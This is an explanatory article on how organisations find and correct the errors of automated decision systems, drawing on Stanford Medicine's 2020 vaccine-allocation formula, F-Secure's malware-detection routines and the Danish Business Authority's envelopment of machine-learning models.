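# How organisations detect and correct the errors of automated systems

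## What is an error-correcting routine, and why do automated systems need one?

An automated decision system is software that uses fixed rules or a model trained on past data to make a decision, or to produce a score or recommendation on which a decision is based. Such systems decide whether card payments go through and, in some cities, rank homeless people for housing. Some of their results will be wrong, so an organisation that uses one needs an error-correcting routine, which is a regular way of finding wrong results, correcting them and changing the system that produced them.

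A blocked payment is enough to show the parts. Suppose a bank's fraud software stops any large purchase far from the customer's registered address. A customer who moved to a new city last week tries to buy a washing machine there, and the bank has not yet entered her new address. If everything goes well, six things happen:

1. A signal: the payment fails in the shop and the customer phones the bank.
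2. A judgement that the result is wrong: a clerk confirms who she is, looks at the purchase and concludes that it is no fraud.
3. Repair of the case: the clerk releases the payment.
4. A search for similar cases: somebody pulls the other payments that the same rule stopped and finds out how many came from people who had just moved.
5. A change to the system: the fraud team rewrites the rule to allow for a pending change of address.
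6. A check that the change worked: the team runs the new rule over old payments and then watches live ones, to see whether it stops fewer honest customers without letting more thieves through.

Detection consists of the signal and the judgement, and correction consists of the repair, the search and the change. The bank uses the check to find out whether it has corrected anything.

After the repair, the customer is satisfied, and so is the clerk, whose job is to end calls well. Nobody has to do anything more. Suppose the rule wrongly stops 200 payments a month and 60 of those customers phone. A quick and courteous call centre repairs those 60 cases each month, while the other 140 customers pay some other way or give up, and the rule stays the same. The bank could continue like this for years and get good marks for customer service. The clerk can only talk to customers and release their payments.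 Finding the other cases requires access to other customers' records, changing the rule requires authority over the software, and checking the change requires somebody's time after everyone else has lost interest.

When a faulty algorithm is left uncorrected, repairing its effects can become a routine part of employees' jobs. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a two-year ethnography of one child welfare agency, describes caseworkers who had to take on extra work to repair the disruption that faulty algorithms caused. A study of one agency cannot show how common this is.

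An error here means a result that is factually wrong, unintentionally unfair or contrary to the purpose of the decision. This definition draws on *Bureaucratic routines and error management in algorithmic systems* (Pääkkönen, 2021), which counts unfair and biased results as errors, along with results that defeat the aims of the decision. Because the definition concerns the result rather than the code, software can run exactly as its programmers wrote it and still produce an error.

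The washing machine was a false positive, because the software flagged something it should have let through. A thief's purchase that goes through is a false negative. A customer whose purchase is wrongly blocked can phone the bank from the shop, but a false negative may go unreported until the cardholder reads her statement. In some settings nobody has a reason to report the error at all. A claimant whom a benefits office overpays by mistake, for example, may never mention it. An organisation that waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly about one kind of error, and may then loosen its rules until it has too much of the other, so the check has to count both.

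### Routines on paper and in practice

Organisation researchers usually define a routine as a recognisable, repeated pattern of interdependent actions that several actors carry out. This definition comes from Feldman and Pentland's *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003). Older theory had treated routines as a source of inertia. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) list several scholars who likened routines to computer programs, though some of them also noted that routines adapt. *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000) described routines that changed because the people in them responded to the results of the previous round.

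Feldman and Pentland borrowed a distinction from the French sociologist Bruno Latour to explain how a routine can be both stable and changeable. The ostensive aspect of a routine is its structure, the general idea of how the work goes. The performative aspect is what particular people do on a particular day to carry out the routine.

In the call centre, the written routine might be to confirm the caller's identity, look at the purchase, and then release or refuse it. Suppose a customer fails the security question about her address because her address has changed. The clerk knows the question is meant to confirm identity, so she asks about last month's direct debits instead. She has left the script but still carried out the routine. A colleague who takes three such calls in one morning may mention it to the fraud team, and if that happens often enough, somebody adds the alternative question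 to the manual. The way staff carry out a routine can therefore change the written version, as well as being shaped by it.

A running program executes its rule as written, so what it does cannot depart from the written description. Pääkkönen therefore compares algorithms to the strictest bureaucratic routines, which leave officials no discretion.

People do not always use their judgement. Officials can follow rules mindlessly, and *High Reliability in Digital Organizing* (Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen, 2019) notes that experienced staff can become fixed on a single view of a situation and dismiss whatever contradicts it. The paper claims only that people can, at least in principle, respond to context if the right cue or colleague is there.

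### Irreflexivity and the frame problem

Irreflexivity is a system's inability, while it runs, to take account of relevant facts that its rules or training did not provide for. Pääkkönen takes the idea largely from Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019). Their paper, *Street-Level Algorithms*, compares algorithms with "street-level bureaucrats", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for social workers, police officers, judges and others who apply a general policy to the person in front of them. Such an official can notice that a case does not fit the policy and think again before deciding, whereas an algorithm's error can be corrected only after the decision, and only if somebody who can act on it learns of it.

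The frame problem is the same difficulty from the designers' side. Salovaara and colleagues use the term for the impossibility of preparing a program for situations that its rules do not represent. It comes from a 1969 paper by the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who used it for a narrower puzzle in logic. Designers can always add rules, but some situations will still fall outside them, and the program cannot detect when this happens. In 2019 Salovaara and colleagues argued that the machine learning models of the time had not removed this limit either.

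In December 2020, for example, Stanford Medicine, a hospital system and medical school in California, had 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine for its first wave and used a formula to rank its staff. Only seven of its roughly 1,300 residents and fellows (doctors in training) made the list, although many were treating COVID-19 patients. The list included senior doctors who worked from home.

Stanford Medicine's formula for allocating COVID-19 vaccines gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, and a higher score meant an earlier dose (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*, 2020). *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (BigDATAwire, 2020) reports that employees over 65 or under 25 got points for age, and that other points depended on the job and department: how common COVID-19 was there, how many tests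 came back positive, and what share of the hospital's tests the job accounted for. The formula used no machine learning. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) stresses that people wrote the rules.

In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020), Alisha Tolani, a chief resident, gave one explanation for why the formula passed over residents. Priority depended partly on the unit in which a person worked. Residents rotate between units, so they had no assigned location and got no priority from it, and their age lowered their priority further. The hospital declined to confirm this. If Tolani is right, this is a clear case of irreflexivity, because staff knew that residents worked on the wards, but the formula could not account for someone who worked on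 several wards in turn.

The frame problem is only part of the explanation, because the designers also chose the formula's aim. A hospital will favour older workers if it wants to prevent staff deaths, but bedside workers if it wants to prevent infections. Ross and Brodwin report that the formula seems to have leaned towards preventing deaths and left out workers' actual exposure to the virus. They give the example of a 68-year-old clinician whose age and job put him at high risk on paper, although he now sees patients only by video and meets almost no one in person.

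The hospital's own account shows that the ranking's result was an error, and not a legitimate policy of favouring older staff. Its makers did not want to leave almost all residents and fellows out of the first wave of 5,000 doses. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that the formula placed most of them within the first 10,000 doses, but that the leadership had not recognised that almost none would fall in the first wave.

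Two other Californian health systems, UCSF Medical Center and Kaiser Permanente, relied on panels of experts. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* (2020) reports that nurses and medical residents made up just over half of the first 896 people to get the Pfizer vaccine at UCSF. UCSF had also decided to give priority to staff exposed to patients, and a formula with that aim and a usable entry for residents might have done as well as the panel.

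### One rule, many errors

The formula missed nearly all the residents at once. If dozens of department heads had drawn up lists by hand, some would have forgotten their residents and others would have put them at the top. Software does not vary in this way. Salovaara and colleagues describe digital operations as exact and deterministic, meaning that the same input in the same state gives the same output. They add that anyone can copy the program to other machines at almost no cost. A faulty rule therefore repeats its error in every case that matches it, for as long as it runs.

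Human errors vary more than those of automated systems, because they depend on the clerk, the clerk's mood and the time of day. They are not independent, since a shared prejudice or a bad manual will lead many people to make the same mistake, but the variation makes them easier to detect. Two similar applicants who get different answers can discover the discrepancy by comparing notes, but if all similar applicants get the same wrong answer, the decisions look consistent.

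Because an automated system repeats the same error, the error is easier to correct. Once someone finds the faulty rule, they can search for every case it affected and stop the error everywhere with a single change. Government Technology describes a 2019 study by the physician Ziad Obermeyer and others of software that hospitals used to guide care decisions. The software used past spending on patients to measure how sick they were. Black patients tended to spend less, so it rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. The study estimated that correcting the algorithm would raise the share of Black patients getting the care they needed from 17.7% to 46.5%. All of the scores relied on the same poor measure. Outside researchers had to find the problem, and according to Pääkkönen, the software was retrained after they exposed it.

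### Why did nobody catch it?

Since the 1980s, researchers have studied high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which catch their errors early and work almost without serious error where one would expect accidents. The researchers credit this to collective mindfulness, a shared habit of looking for surprises and putting safety before efficiency. They divide it into five traits, including a preoccupation with failure. In the classic cases, people carry out the core operations. In digital organising, such as malware protection or high-frequency trading, software carries them out, and people monitor and change the software. Software cannot be mindful, so the habit of looking for surprises has to come from the people and procedures around it. Salovaara and colleagues studied a computer security company to find out whether it can.

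Pääkkönen argues that where software works together with people, a flaw in the algorithm does not by itself explain a wrong decision. One must also explain why nobody recognised and corrected the error, or why the attempt failed. He differs from writers who argue directly from irreflexivity to a limit on automation. He cites Jari Autioniemi, who would restrict rule-based systems in public administration mainly to routine tasks with unambiguous criteria, and Ali Alkhatib, who would abandon machine learning where it affects large numbers of people. Pääkkönen accepts that irreflexivity is a source of error, but objects that it explains little about what the organisation did next. His article is conceptual, relies on other people's case studies, and leaves the testing to later research.

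He mentions Stanford only in passing, as an example of rules that were too simple, but the dates support his argument better. On Thursday 17 December the chief residents wrote to the leadership that, as they understood it, someone had identified the error on Tuesday and the hospital had decided not to revise the plan before Friday's launch. Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) quotes the letter and the apology after Friday's protest, in which the leaders conceded that they "should have acted more swiftly to address the errors". Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, would not tell The Stanford Daily whether the leadership had known beforehand. He said that the lists were drafts for review, that people took them as final when they went out, and that the hospital began to correct course on Thursday morning.

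The residents' account and Sehgal's conflict, and the public record does not show which is right, but both describe a failure outside the formula itself. If the residents are right, the hospital had seen the error and recognised it as one by Tuesday, but did not correct it. If Sehgal is right, the hospital had a review to catch such errors, but the lists went out before the review could catch this one.

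The error would not have been hard to see. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that the hospital could have emailed staff to ask for their job, age and level of training, and would quickly have seen who ranked highest. A neurology resident told NPR that people had reviewed the results several times, but that no department chair or chief resident had taken part. If so, the reviewers were the wrong people, because they could read the list without noticing who was missing from it.

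Once the protest had made the error public, the remaining steps went quickly. By Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine. The hospital looked beyond the group that complained and extended the first wave to everyone who worked with patients, including respiratory therapists and food service staff. It dropped the formula and asked department heads to name the people at highest risk. To check progress, it set up a public dashboard with the timeline, the number of people vaccinated and the expected shipments. These figures track the pace of the campaign but cannot by themselves show whether the most exposed staff came first. The chief residents' new places on hospital committees may be a better check on that, because chief residents would notice if a resident were left out.

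## How does a company whose core work is automated catch its own errors?

F-Secure, a company in Helsinki, sells protection against malware, which is software that spies on a computer, damages it or locks its owner out of their files until they pay. When Salovaara and colleagues studied F-Secure for their 2019 article, it had about 950 employees in 20 offices and identified and acted on more than a million threats on a typical day. People could look at only a small fraction of these, so the software had to act alone, and the staff needed other ways to find out when it was wrong.

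F-Secure's software makes three checks on a customer's computer. When the computer tries to open a web address, the software looks the address up and blocks it if F-Secure has listed it as dangerous. It compares any data that arrives with the fingerprints of known malware. After that, it watches the computer for suspicious behaviour. All three checks depend on rules that F-Secure's analysts keep changing, and a customer's computer usually downloads updated rules several times a day.

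A rule that is too narrow lets malware in, and one that is too broad blocks safe content. One analyst thought the worst case would be blocking google.com and telling customers that Google was malicious. People who write malware also look for ways around existing protection, so a good rule can stop working even if nobody changes it.

In *Flexibility vs. Structure*, a 2015 paper on the same company, Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen called this a state of constant anomaly. At any time, F-Secure was working on one to ten malware families that it knew it did not detect well enough. Until it had better rules, it had to choose which kind of error it preferred. For example, it could not shut customers out of their online bank over a small chance of infection, so it let such sites through, watched them closely and relied on the other checks.

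### How the researchers studied F-Secure

For the 2019 article, Salovaara and colleagues held 15 interviews, about 16 hours in all, with directors, senior researchers, team leaders and managers of particular services. They collected 13 detailed accounts of difficult problems and had further records on eight of them. One of the study's researchers also sat beside two analysts for half a day each, taking notes and asking questions when the work allowed.

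They sorted this material under the five traits of a high-reliability organisation to see whether F-Secure had them. Then they went through every way the company gathered information and worked out which action the information led to.

F-Secure's managers helped choose the interviewees at each stage. Several entries in the interview list have the same job title, workplace and years of service, so the researchers probably spoke to fewer than 15 people.

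### The five traits

Research on high-reliability organisations began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin were interested in a growing number of catastrophes that seemed to come partly or wholly from the way organisations worked. Karl Weick soon joined them. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, had already argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on each other, however good the management. The Berkeley group and its successors pointed out that many such systems hardly ever fail, and tried to find out what their staff do differently.

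In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reduced the answer to five traits that together produce collective mindfulness. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of their paper, explains mindfulness as a rich awareness of detail and a capacity for action, so an organisation whose people worry but have no power to change anything would not count as mindful.

Salovaara and colleagues found operations at F-Secure that fitted each trait:

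| Trait | Meaning | What F-Secure did |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Expecting that something may already be going wrong, and learning from near misses | Tested new rules before release; ran some rules in a "soft" mode; asked customers to report problems; hunted for new threats; ran "honeypots", vulnerable servers that attract attacks; analysed algorithms; exchanged malware samples with competitors; examined samples on an isolated network |
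| Reluctance to simplify interpretations | Distrusting the obvious explanation | Looked for further samples; ran malware to reproduce its behaviour; compared the verdicts of different detection engines; held post-mortems |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keeping a current picture of the work and its dangers | Read logs; ran programs that monitor logs; asked customers to report problems |
| Commitment to resilience | Recovering from surprises and learning from them | Formed teams for single problems; held post-mortems; wrote the lessons into the rules |
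| Under-specification of structures | Keeping procedures loose enough for a problem to reach whoever can solve it | Changed rules; patched false positives; wrote rules against single files; escalated difficult cases |

Customer reports and post-mortems each appear twice, so the table contains 20 different operations. The fifth trait has an awkward name, which Weick and Sutcliffe later changed to "deference to expertise", according to The Field Guide. The new name better describes what F-Secure did when a junior analyst passed a problem to a specialist.

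The classic research also stressed the importance of people reporting their own mistakes. The Field Guide mentions an engineer who received champagne for admitting a costly error, and a sailor who won a commendation for reporting a lost tool, even though his report grounded every aircraft. Self-reporting was less evident at F-Secure. When asked about reporting errors, one informant described a regular meeting and said that it was not really self-reporting, but that staff asked a lot of questions there and so made few errors. Asking before acting is a good habit, but it does not reveal the mistakes of people who felt too sure to ask.

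### Testing a rule before it can do harm

When analysts at F-Secure examine a new group of suspicious samples, they try from the start to write a rule that describes what is suspicious about them. A good rule matches a whole family of malware. Before a rule goes live, the company tests it by hand and automatically for mistakes and conflicts with existing rules, because a tiny difference in a rule can change its behaviour completely.

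Sometimes the analysts then release the rule in soft mode, which they also call a dry run. The rule runs on real data and reports what it matches, but it blocks nothing. Suppose a new rule matches 3,000 files on its first day, and 2,900 of them are the same payroll program. Many offices would have had trouble paying their staff if the rule had blocked those files, but soft mode lets the analyst narrow it before turning on blocking.

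The two precautions find different errors. A pretest can contain only the situations that somebody thought of including, so it suffers from the frame problem as much as the rule does. Soft mode tests the rule on whatever customers have on their computers, but it lets through any real malware that the rule matches during the trial. It also shows only what the rule matches, so an analyst can learn a lot about false positives but very little about the malware that the rule misses.

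Salovaara and colleagues do not report how often F-Secure used soft mode, how long a trial lasted or how many bad rules it exposed. The case for such precautions rests more on the damage that errors can do without them. A company that can update every customer's protection within hours can also spread a harmful error that quickly, as the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024 when its faulty update crashed computers around the world.

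### Noticing that something is wrong

The detection software cannot detect its own errors, so F-Secure has to look for signs of them elsewhere, including in reports from customers. Customers can call a help desk or fill in a web form, and they have good reason to describe the problem carefully because they depend on the service. They are also spread around the world, like the malware. Once, a rule matched the wrong kind of files and caused false alarms for 70 or 80 users. The analyst who described this considered 80 users a lot, even though F-Secure's software ran on millions of computers.

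Here too, complaints mostly reveal false positives, because malware hides from its victims. F-Secure therefore also uses logs, the records its software sends back from customers' computers. Analysts search and chart the logs to decide what needs attention first. Other programs monitor the incoming data continuously and email research analysts when they find an anomaly.

Analysts still have to interpret what the logs show. F-Secure has a live map of detections that lists the most common infections of the past 24 hours. According to one analyst, when a new detection suddenly jumps to the top of this list, there is either a massive infection or a false positive. The detection count is high in both cases, so an analyst has to examine what the rule is matching to determine whether it is protecting many people and must stay, or blocking them for no reason and must be removed.

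### The old rules that blocked too much

In one case, customers reported many false positives among blocked web addresses, which worried the analyst responsible for the blocking. The analysts traced most of these errors to old rules that rated an address as malicious if it met certain criteria. The rules were clearly too aggressive, but they also caught quite a lot of sites that really were malicious.

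The analysts examined all the addresses that the rule covered, although it would have been easier to unblock only the ones customers had complained about. Most of the addresses the rule covered were in China or Russia, and few of F-Secure's customers visited them.

This finding made both possible errors look less serious. Keeping the rule would wrongly block some sites, but few customers wanted them, and removing it would expose few customers to the malicious ones. The choice would have been much harder if the rule had covered popular banks.

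The analysts wanted a lasting repair, but it would take time, and meanwhile they had to decide whether to remove the rule. Removing it would end its false positives at once, but people could then reach the malicious sites it had been blocking. F-Secure would have to rely on its other two checks to recognise the malware when it arrived or when it began to act. The analyst called this a temporary sacrifice. The other checks made it bearable, since an organisation with only one check would have had to choose between wrongly blocking people and leaving them unprotected.

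The episode shows how F-Secure noticed and analysed an error, but Salovaara and colleagues do not say what the analysts decided or whether anyone later checked that the false positives had stopped.

The rules were old, and the analysts became concerned about them only after customers complained. Testing before release would not have helped if the rules worked well when they were new and the web later changed. None of the 20 operations in the table is clearly a regular review of old rules. Although the company had many ways to discover missing rules, it seems to have relied on complaints to find outdated ones.

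### Buying time

F-Secure divides its analysts into two units. The response unit deals with current problems around the clock. In 2015, according to Salovaara and colleagues, it worked in three eight-hour shifts from Kuala Lumpur. The research unit takes the hardest cases and looks for new threats.

A customer's problem first reaches the front-end team of the response unit. If that team cannot solve it within one or two hours, it passes the problem to more experienced analysts, who can pass it to a back-end team of experts. If the experts cannot solve it in a few hours, it goes to the research unit. The company must also respond to customers' critical cases within 30 minutes and solve high-priority ones within two hours. Other cases have deadlines of eight or 24 hours.

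Many organisations escalate problems to get faster decisions, but Salovaara and colleagues stress that F-Secure does it to take time pressure off the front-end team. An analyst who has to close a difficult case before the end of his shift may settle for a guess, but he has no reason to if he can hand the case on. In a serious escalation, specialists drop everything else and work together until they have solved the problem. An informant called this kind of attention very expensive.

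In one case, malware on a product reviewer's computer blocked the installation of F-Secure's software. The company sent the case past its front-end team to the second level and then the third. Three of its best people, including product and malware specialists, worked on the problem and prepared a backup plan in case the first repair failed. This is a good example of a team improvising, but an ordinary customer with the same problem might have waited longer, because a reviewer can damage a security company's reputation.

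F-Secure uses deliberately narrow repairs to protect customers while its experts work on better ones. An analyst gave an example involving Flash, Adobe's program for playing videos and animations in web browsers. Attackers had found a security hole in Flash that Adobe had not yet fixed. The analyst asked the response unit to add a rule against the one malicious file that F-Secure had. If the attackers used the same file against everybody, the rule would protect customers for a while and give F-Secure time to write a better one. When an overly broad rule blocks safe content instead, F-Secure can send out a patch that stops the rule from blocking that particular content.

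A rule that matches only one file is unlikely to block anything safe, so an analyst can release it in a hurry. But an attacker can easily evade it by altering the file. An informant said that detections written on call very often match a single sample because nobody on call has time for thorough analysis. These rules are useful only if someone later replaces them, and on a busy shift the next urgent case will seem more important.

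The post-mortem gives somebody the job of coming back. After a significant escalation F-Secure's own procedures require one, and it proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The analysts bring the situation under control.
2. They gather what they know about the case and look for its cause, including any failure in the company's own process.
3. They ask what would have prevented it, or at least made it less likely.
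4. They make a short-term and a long-term plan, which may tighten a process, add a test or put a new item on a checklist.

Since software repeats its errors, even a single failure justifies this work. It also helps that the review is compulsory, because people who are tired after an emergency and have other work waiting can easily find a reason to skip it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper about what AI developers could learn from past disasters, similarly argues that it matters whether an organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a safety concern as decisive, so that nobody has to argue the matter each time. At F-Secure, however, the obligation begins with an escalation, so a fault that annoys a few thousand people but never becomes an emergency may escape review. Salovaara and colleagues quote staff on the purpose of post-mortems but do not follow one from the failure to the resulting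 change, so it is hard to tell how much the reviews achieved.

### Three layers

To explain how the 20 operations work together, Salovaara and colleagues borrowed a distinction from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. Epistemic operations, such as reading a log, are for gathering and interpreting information, while pragmatic operations, such as changing a rule, are for making decisions and acting on them. In soft mode, a rule that would normally trigger an action only gathers information.

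Preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and sensitivity to operations consist almost entirely of gathering information. Commitment to resilience and under-specification of structures consist of acting on it. An organisation could therefore excel at the first three traits and correct nothing. This happened at Stanford if its chief residents were right that the hospital knew about the problem with its vaccine list on Tuesday.

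The researchers then grouped the operations into three layers, which are parts of the company and not the three checks on a customer's computer.

The core layer automatically detects and removes malware. It includes a second detection engine from another company, which gives an independent verdict on the same data. Everything in this layer follows rules and is subject to the frame problem.

In the improvement layer, analysts look for failures of the core and change rules that do not fit what is happening on customers' computers. Since the analysts can also make mistakes, the layer includes tests that their new rules must pass before release.

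Analysts in the anticipation layer look for threats that nobody at F-Secure knows about yet. They follow blogs and social media, run the honeypots and exchange samples with competitors. Their work is meant to compensate for a weakness of the improvement layer, where staff mostly react to problems that have already appeared. People who work on such problems every day can become fixed on the kinds they know. Researchers call this entrenchment, and it is the human counterpart of the frame problem.

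Suppose somebody writes a new kind of malware that copies passwords without victims noticing. The core has no rule for it and lets it through. The help desk receives no calls, so the improvement layer has nothing to repair. Then the malware infects one of F-Secure's honeypots, or a competitor sends a sample. An analyst in the research unit works out how it behaves, the improvement layer adds a rule, and after the next download the core blocks the malware on every customer's computer. Without the anticipation layer, F-Secure might not have learned about the malware until newspapers reported it.

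No higher layer catches the anticipation layer's failures. Exchanging samples with competitors partly makes up for this, because theirs come from people with different customers and habits. But the exchange will not reveal anything the whole industry overlooks.

Salovaara and colleagues conclude that, outside the core, either people or software can gather information, but people have to carry out the pragmatic operations. Their own classification does not quite support this, because they count testing new rules as pragmatic, and much of that testing is automatic. A safer conclusion is that software at F-Secure could stop a bad change, but people decided what the change should be.

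### Do front-line staff need to learn from a repaired fault?

An analyst told the researchers that after an escalation, he and his colleagues look at the problem and learn from it, and then that kind of escalation stops happening. When asked how the response unit learns from what the specialists have worked out, he replied, "They don't learn. I mean they don't need to."

There is a good argument for writing lessons into software. On an aircraft carrier, a lesson has to reach everyone who does the job, and some of them will forget it or leave. At F-Secure, an analyst writes the lesson into a rule and the software applies it everywhere, so new employees do not have to know about a fault that can no longer occur. Salovaara and colleagues point out that the edit both describes the remedy and carries it out. It can also serve as documentation, because whoever edits a rule can see from its comments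 what it does, as an informant told them for the 2015 paper.

But the argument applies only when the same fault recurs. Other informants in the study said that cases reach the specialists because malware writers constantly find new ways round known solutions. The next case will be similar to the last one but not identical, and the front-end team will see it first. Its analysts have to decide whether a confusing complaint is a customer's mistake or the beginning of something serious. It would help them to know how the last serious infection began, for example with three people complaining about slow printers, but the rule that blocks the malware does not contain that information.

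The company's post-mortems are also evidence against the analyst's remark. They can lead to a tighter process or a new checklist item, which has no effect until people learn to follow it.

Leaving all the learning to the software carries a further danger. Salovaara and colleagues cite Brian Butler and Peter Gray's argument that reliable computer systems can make an organisation less reliable because staff stop paying attention, while unreliable ones keep them alert. A response unit that never hears about failures could easily come to believe there are none. The remark was one person's view of colleagues in the response unit, and the article includes no reply from them. The remark is best read as true of repairing rules but a poor principle for training people.

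### Did these routines make F-Secure reliable?

AV-Test, an organisation that evaluates security software, rated F-Secure's protection the best on the market for five years in the 2010s. But F-Secure would not give the researchers any performance figures, for reasons of competition and security, so they had no error rate and could not compare the company's performance before and after it introduced a routine. Its success might equally have come from better engineers or a larger supply of samples.

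Salovaara and colleagues also had no comparison firm. A mediocre competitor may well have tested its rules, run a help desk and held post-mortems too. They describe using a second detection engine as common in the industry, and competitors obviously took part in exchanging samples. These two operations may be valuable, but they cannot explain why F-Secure did better than companies that also had them.

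The method made it likely that the researchers would find the five traits. They asked prepared questions about each trait, such as whether a team's daily work had similarities to air traffic control. Most people will find some similarity if asked. The researchers then took the large number of matching operations as evidence that F-Secure was a high-reliability organisation, but many ordinary software companies could produce a long list of tests, logs and reviews.

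Salovaara and colleagues changed their finding on one trait, sensitivity to operations, between their two publications. In 2015, after ten interviews, they reported that they had not observed it. They suggested that software had taken over the work of following events in real time, and wondered whether digital organisations typically lack this trait. In 2019 they reported finding it in the customer reports and the monitoring of logs. By then they had held more interviews and watched analysts use the logs, so they may simply have learned more. They may also have stretched the concept. In the older research it meant a crew's shared and constant awareness of what was going on, and an email from a monitoring program only loosely fits that meaning. They do not discuss the change in the 2019 article, and this trait has the weakest support of the five.

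The researchers admit that they did not witness an extreme escalation and relied on what informants remembered. This is a serious limitation because the theory is mainly about how organisations avoid rare disasters. Two half-days of observing analysts can show how they work on an ordinary day, but not what they do when several things fail at once.

Better evidence would need a sensible measure, which is hard to find. In 2015 Salovaara and colleagues suggested measuring how much of the decision logic people had to change. Steady small changes would indicate a healthy balance, and frequent drastic ones would suggest that the system was too rigid. They had no data to test this, and the measure would not show whether the changes were right. Counting reported errors can also mislead. The Field Guide describes a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson in which better-led nursing units reported more errors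 because they were more open about them. Similarly, a company with good routines for finding errors could appear to make more of them than a company that doesn't check.

In their 2019 article, Salovaara and colleagues suggest that most high-reliability organisations could have the same three layers, but later warn that the findings do not automatically extend to other settings. The warning is sounder, because F-Secure had customers who wanted to report errors and analysts who could read a faulty rule and replace it the same day. An organisation without these advantages could copy all 20 operations and still benefit much less from them.

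### Later uses of the model

Other writers have argued for using the five traits, but their arguments do not add to the evidence that the traits prevent errors. Shortly before the F-Secure article appeared, Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that where AI errors could be catastrophic, the people and the AI must together function as a high-reliability organisation. He also noted that, in the theory, such an organisation treats a period without failures as a sign that it is not looking hard enough. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies the same principles to groups of AI agents, which are programs that pursue tasks with some independence.

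For *High Reliability Organizing in Digital Platforms*, Alsahli (2023) did fieldwork on the support function of an online marketplace, where problems include incidents between users. She found routines for preventing and resolving incidents, both of which kept evolving. This extends the approach to a business very different from malware protection, but it is another case study of a single company. It is also not an independent test, because Kalle Lyytinen, one of the three researchers who studied F-Secure, supervised the dissertation.

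*Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) criticises the underlying theory. It accepts that the research has identified communication patterns that help safety, but argues that the research simplifies the processes that undermine its own recommendations. The F-Secure study is open to this objection. For example, its account of escalation contains no case where a junior analyst kept quiet or the specialists were too busy to help. There may have been none, but managers helped to select the informants, and these are the stories managers are least likely to hear.

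Pääkkönen, who cites Salovaara and colleagues' study of F-Secure, argues that irreflexivity becomes a problem when an organisation fails to coordinate its other routines with the automated one. F-Secure was well placed to do this because it kept its detection rules in one central system and employed the people who changed them. Salovaara and colleagues doubt that their findings would hold in every organisation that lacks such a system. If one agency collects the data, another runs the software and a third acts on the result, an analyst who finds a bad rule may have no right to change it and may not know whom to contact.

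## How can an organisation correct a model whose results it cannot explain?

When F-Secure's analysts found a rule that blocked too much, they could read and rewrite it. A neural network instead calculates its results from an input using many adjustable numbers, often tens of millions, which a training procedure sets by working through past examples. The developers understand the mathematics, but they usually cannot tell why the network got a particular document wrong, and they have no faulty rule to rewrite.

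The Danish Business Authority, a government agency with about 700 employees, has faced this problem. Danish companies register and file their annual statements through its online portal, and the agency checks what they send for mistakes and fraud. Its register holds about 809,000 companies, which file some 292,000 annual statements a year. In 2017 the agency set up a Machine Learning Lab to help with the checking.

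*Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) examined eight of the lab's projects. Two models searched auditors' statements for violations, one looked for signs of fraud among new companies, and one predicted bankruptcy. Others read identity documents, looked for missing signatures and checked companies' industry codes. The eighth was to recommend content on the portal.

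The researchers held 21 interviews with 14 people between August 2018 and October 2020. Nine of the 14 worked in the lab, and only two were case workers at the agency. The agency half funded the post of one researcher, the doctoral student Per Rådberg Nagbøl. He spent about every other working day there and kept a diary from September 2017. This gave the team unusually good access, but Nagbøl was also designing the agency's evaluation procedures, so he was studying work he helped to shape.

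### Who builds a model and who answers for it

Most projects begin when case workers, the officials who handle registrations and statements, bring a problem to the lab. The lab's data scientists build a prototype with their help. A steering committee then decides whether the agency will use the model. If the committee approves, external consultants put the model into production and maintain it. The case workers are responsible for the accuracy of its results, so they evaluate it and have it retrained when necessary.

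It makes sense for case workers to check the model's results. A consultant can tell that the program is running, but recognising a wrong result requires knowledge of company law. The case workers are also responsible for the decision. Jason, a team leader at the lab (all names are pseudonyms), explained that if a company takes the agency to court for dissolving it, the agency must document the human decision.

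The people who notice an error cannot repair the model, so they have to talk regularly with the people who can, who may never see the error themselves. These conversations were not always easy. A case worker from a partner organisation said that hearing a data scientist explain a model was like hearing a teacher explain brain surgery to five-year-olds.

### Five kinds of envelope

Envelopment means limiting a model's tasks, data, inputs, outputs and purposes so that people can use it safely even if nobody can explain its results. The idea comes from factories. A robot arm's work envelope is the space it can reach, and factories mark this space on the floor so that people stay out of it and the arm does not need to recognise them. *AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) distinguished five ways to envelop software, and Asatiani and colleagues looked for them at the agency.

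A boundary envelope limits the situations a model handles and prevents errors on cases unlike its training data. The agency found it needed one when an outside tester gave the signature model a picture of a wooden toy animal and the model classified it as a signed document. The model had learned only from scans and photographs of black-and-white documents, so the agency added a filter that first checks whether an image shows a document. The lab also prefers many small, loosely connected models to one large one, because a fault in a small model does less damage.

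An organisation uses a training-data envelope to control what a model learns from and prevent it from picking up a bias or an outdated pattern. The agency rejected online learning, in which a model keeps learning from new cases by itself. Its models stay the same until people retrain them on data they have examined. Online learning would let the models adapt faster to new kinds of fraud, but the same document might get one answer in May and another in June without anyone having approved the change.

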